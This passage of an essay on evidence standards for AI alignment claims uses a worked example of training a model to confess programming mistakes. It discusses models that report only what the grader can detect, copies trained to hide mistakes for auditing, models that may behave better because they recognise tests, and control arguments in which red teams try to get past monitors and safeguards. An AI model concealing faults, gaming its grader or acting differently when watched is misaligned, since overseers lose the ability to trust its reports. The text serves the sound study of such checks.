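To support a behaviour claim, the company collects 1,000 new programs of the kind used in training and has specialists check them thoroughly. The specialists find mistakes in 200. The model reported 190 of these and wrongly confessed in 40 of the other 800. If the company had counted only the mistakes reported, a model that always confessed could have got a perfect score.

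Testing a generalisation claim requires programs with mistakes that the training grader would have missed, such as faults that take a specialist a day to find. The model must have had a realistic chance of noticing some of them, since even an honest model cannot report a fault it does not know about. The company compares the model with a baseline that had the same tasks and amount of training but was rewarded for generally helpful reports, and it repeats both kinds of training five times. If the baseline reports 50% of the hidden mistakes and the model reports 80%, with an improvement in every run, the training has a real effect on unfamiliar mistakes. The result might also mean that the model is honest in some cases and follows a rival rule in others, so the company should examine the 20% that the model did not report.

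"Honesty" covers much more than reporting programming mistakes. A model could reliably report those mistakes and still flatter a user about a bad business plan. If the company means honesty in general, it has to test situations like that too. Otherwise it should use a narrower word.

To test a representation claim, researchers compare the network's activity after mistakes the grader could find, after mistakes it could not, and after correct work. They look for a signal that tracks mistakes whether or not the grader could find them. Strengthening that signal after correct work should make the model report a mistake, and weakening it after a real mistake should stop the model from reporting it. Researchers then change the signal for whether the grader will notice. If the model's reports change a lot, it has probably learned to report what the grader can find.

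A motivation claim needs further tests. Following Højmark and colleagues, the company teaches one copy of the model that graders now prefer reports without admitted faults, and another that they prefer full reports. If the model is honest, both copies should report their mistakes. The company also checks mistakes in work taken from real use. Finally, it trains the model further on ordinary tasks, without rewarding the reports, to see whether the model still reports more mistakes than the baseline does.

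Finally, the company trains ten other copies to hide one kind of mistake and mixes them with ten copies without that training. Auditors have to identify the ones trained to hide it. If they find six of the ten and wrongly flag none of the others, a clean audit of the real model would be useful evidence but far from proof, because it would lower the probability of concealment from 50% to 29%.

If the results for motivation are unclear, the company should drop the phrase "learns honesty" from its claim. It could write that in all five runs, training increased the share of hidden programming mistakes the model reported, from an average of 50% to 80%. Readers could then decide whether this is enough for their intended use.

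### Objections

No current method could probably meet these standards for motivation claims about the most capable models, but a developer who cannot support such a claim does not have to make it. The weaker standards are achievable. OpenAI's study used a matched baseline, and researchers studying small agents have run conflict tests for years. Extra runs and careful checking cost money, so it makes sense to spend more on them when failure would do more harm.

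A stronger objection is that people do not need to know why a model behaves well, as long as it does. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between relying on what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection and what a typical person would, he would probably choose Claude, though he calls it a close decision. He is still very worried about future models.

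Good behaviour is enough evidence when the model's future work resembles its past work and people can notice and correct mistakes. A plan that depends on the model acting well where nobody can check needs stronger evidence, because past behaviour is evidence about those situations only if the model does not treat them differently. The stronger standards include tests of whether it does.

Weak inspection tools are a reason to avoid claims about a model's representations rather than accept them without evidence. Some researchers will think inspection is too immature to be part of any standard, and the AuditBench results give them good reason. But even weak tools can be useful for refuting a claim, as in the work by Zhao and colleagues on refusal.

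The list of possible rival explanations is also endless, so developers could not exclude them all, and other sciences do not require this. Developers should test the rivals that they and an outside team can think of, giving priority to those that would lead the model to do something harmful in its planned use. They can ignore a rival that predicts the same behavior in every situation the model will face, unless their claim is about the model's representations or motives. Broad held-out tests may also catch rivals that nobody has named. Some will remain, so developers should say who searched for rivals and for how long, and withdraw the claim if someone finds one that explains the results equally well.

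### When a standard cannot be met

A developer who cannot meet a standard can make a weaker claim, but then has to change the plan to match. If the company in the example gave its model unsupervised access to customers' systems because the model had learned honesty, a narrower claim about programming mistakes does not justify that access.

The alternative is to use safeguards that do not depend on what the model learned. The company could limit the model's tools, have another system monitor its actions, and require a person to approve any step that is hard to reverse. These safeguards need evidence too. In a control argument, a red team plays the part of a model that wants to cause harm and tries to get past the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about Anthropic's monitoring show that developers cannot take a safeguard's reliability for granted. If neither the claim nor the safeguards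 are good enough, the company should not use the model for that task.

Safeguards can work even when researchers disagree about the model. Anthropic and AISI have not settled whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. Leaving internet access off by default reduces the danger to outsiders whichever explanation is right.
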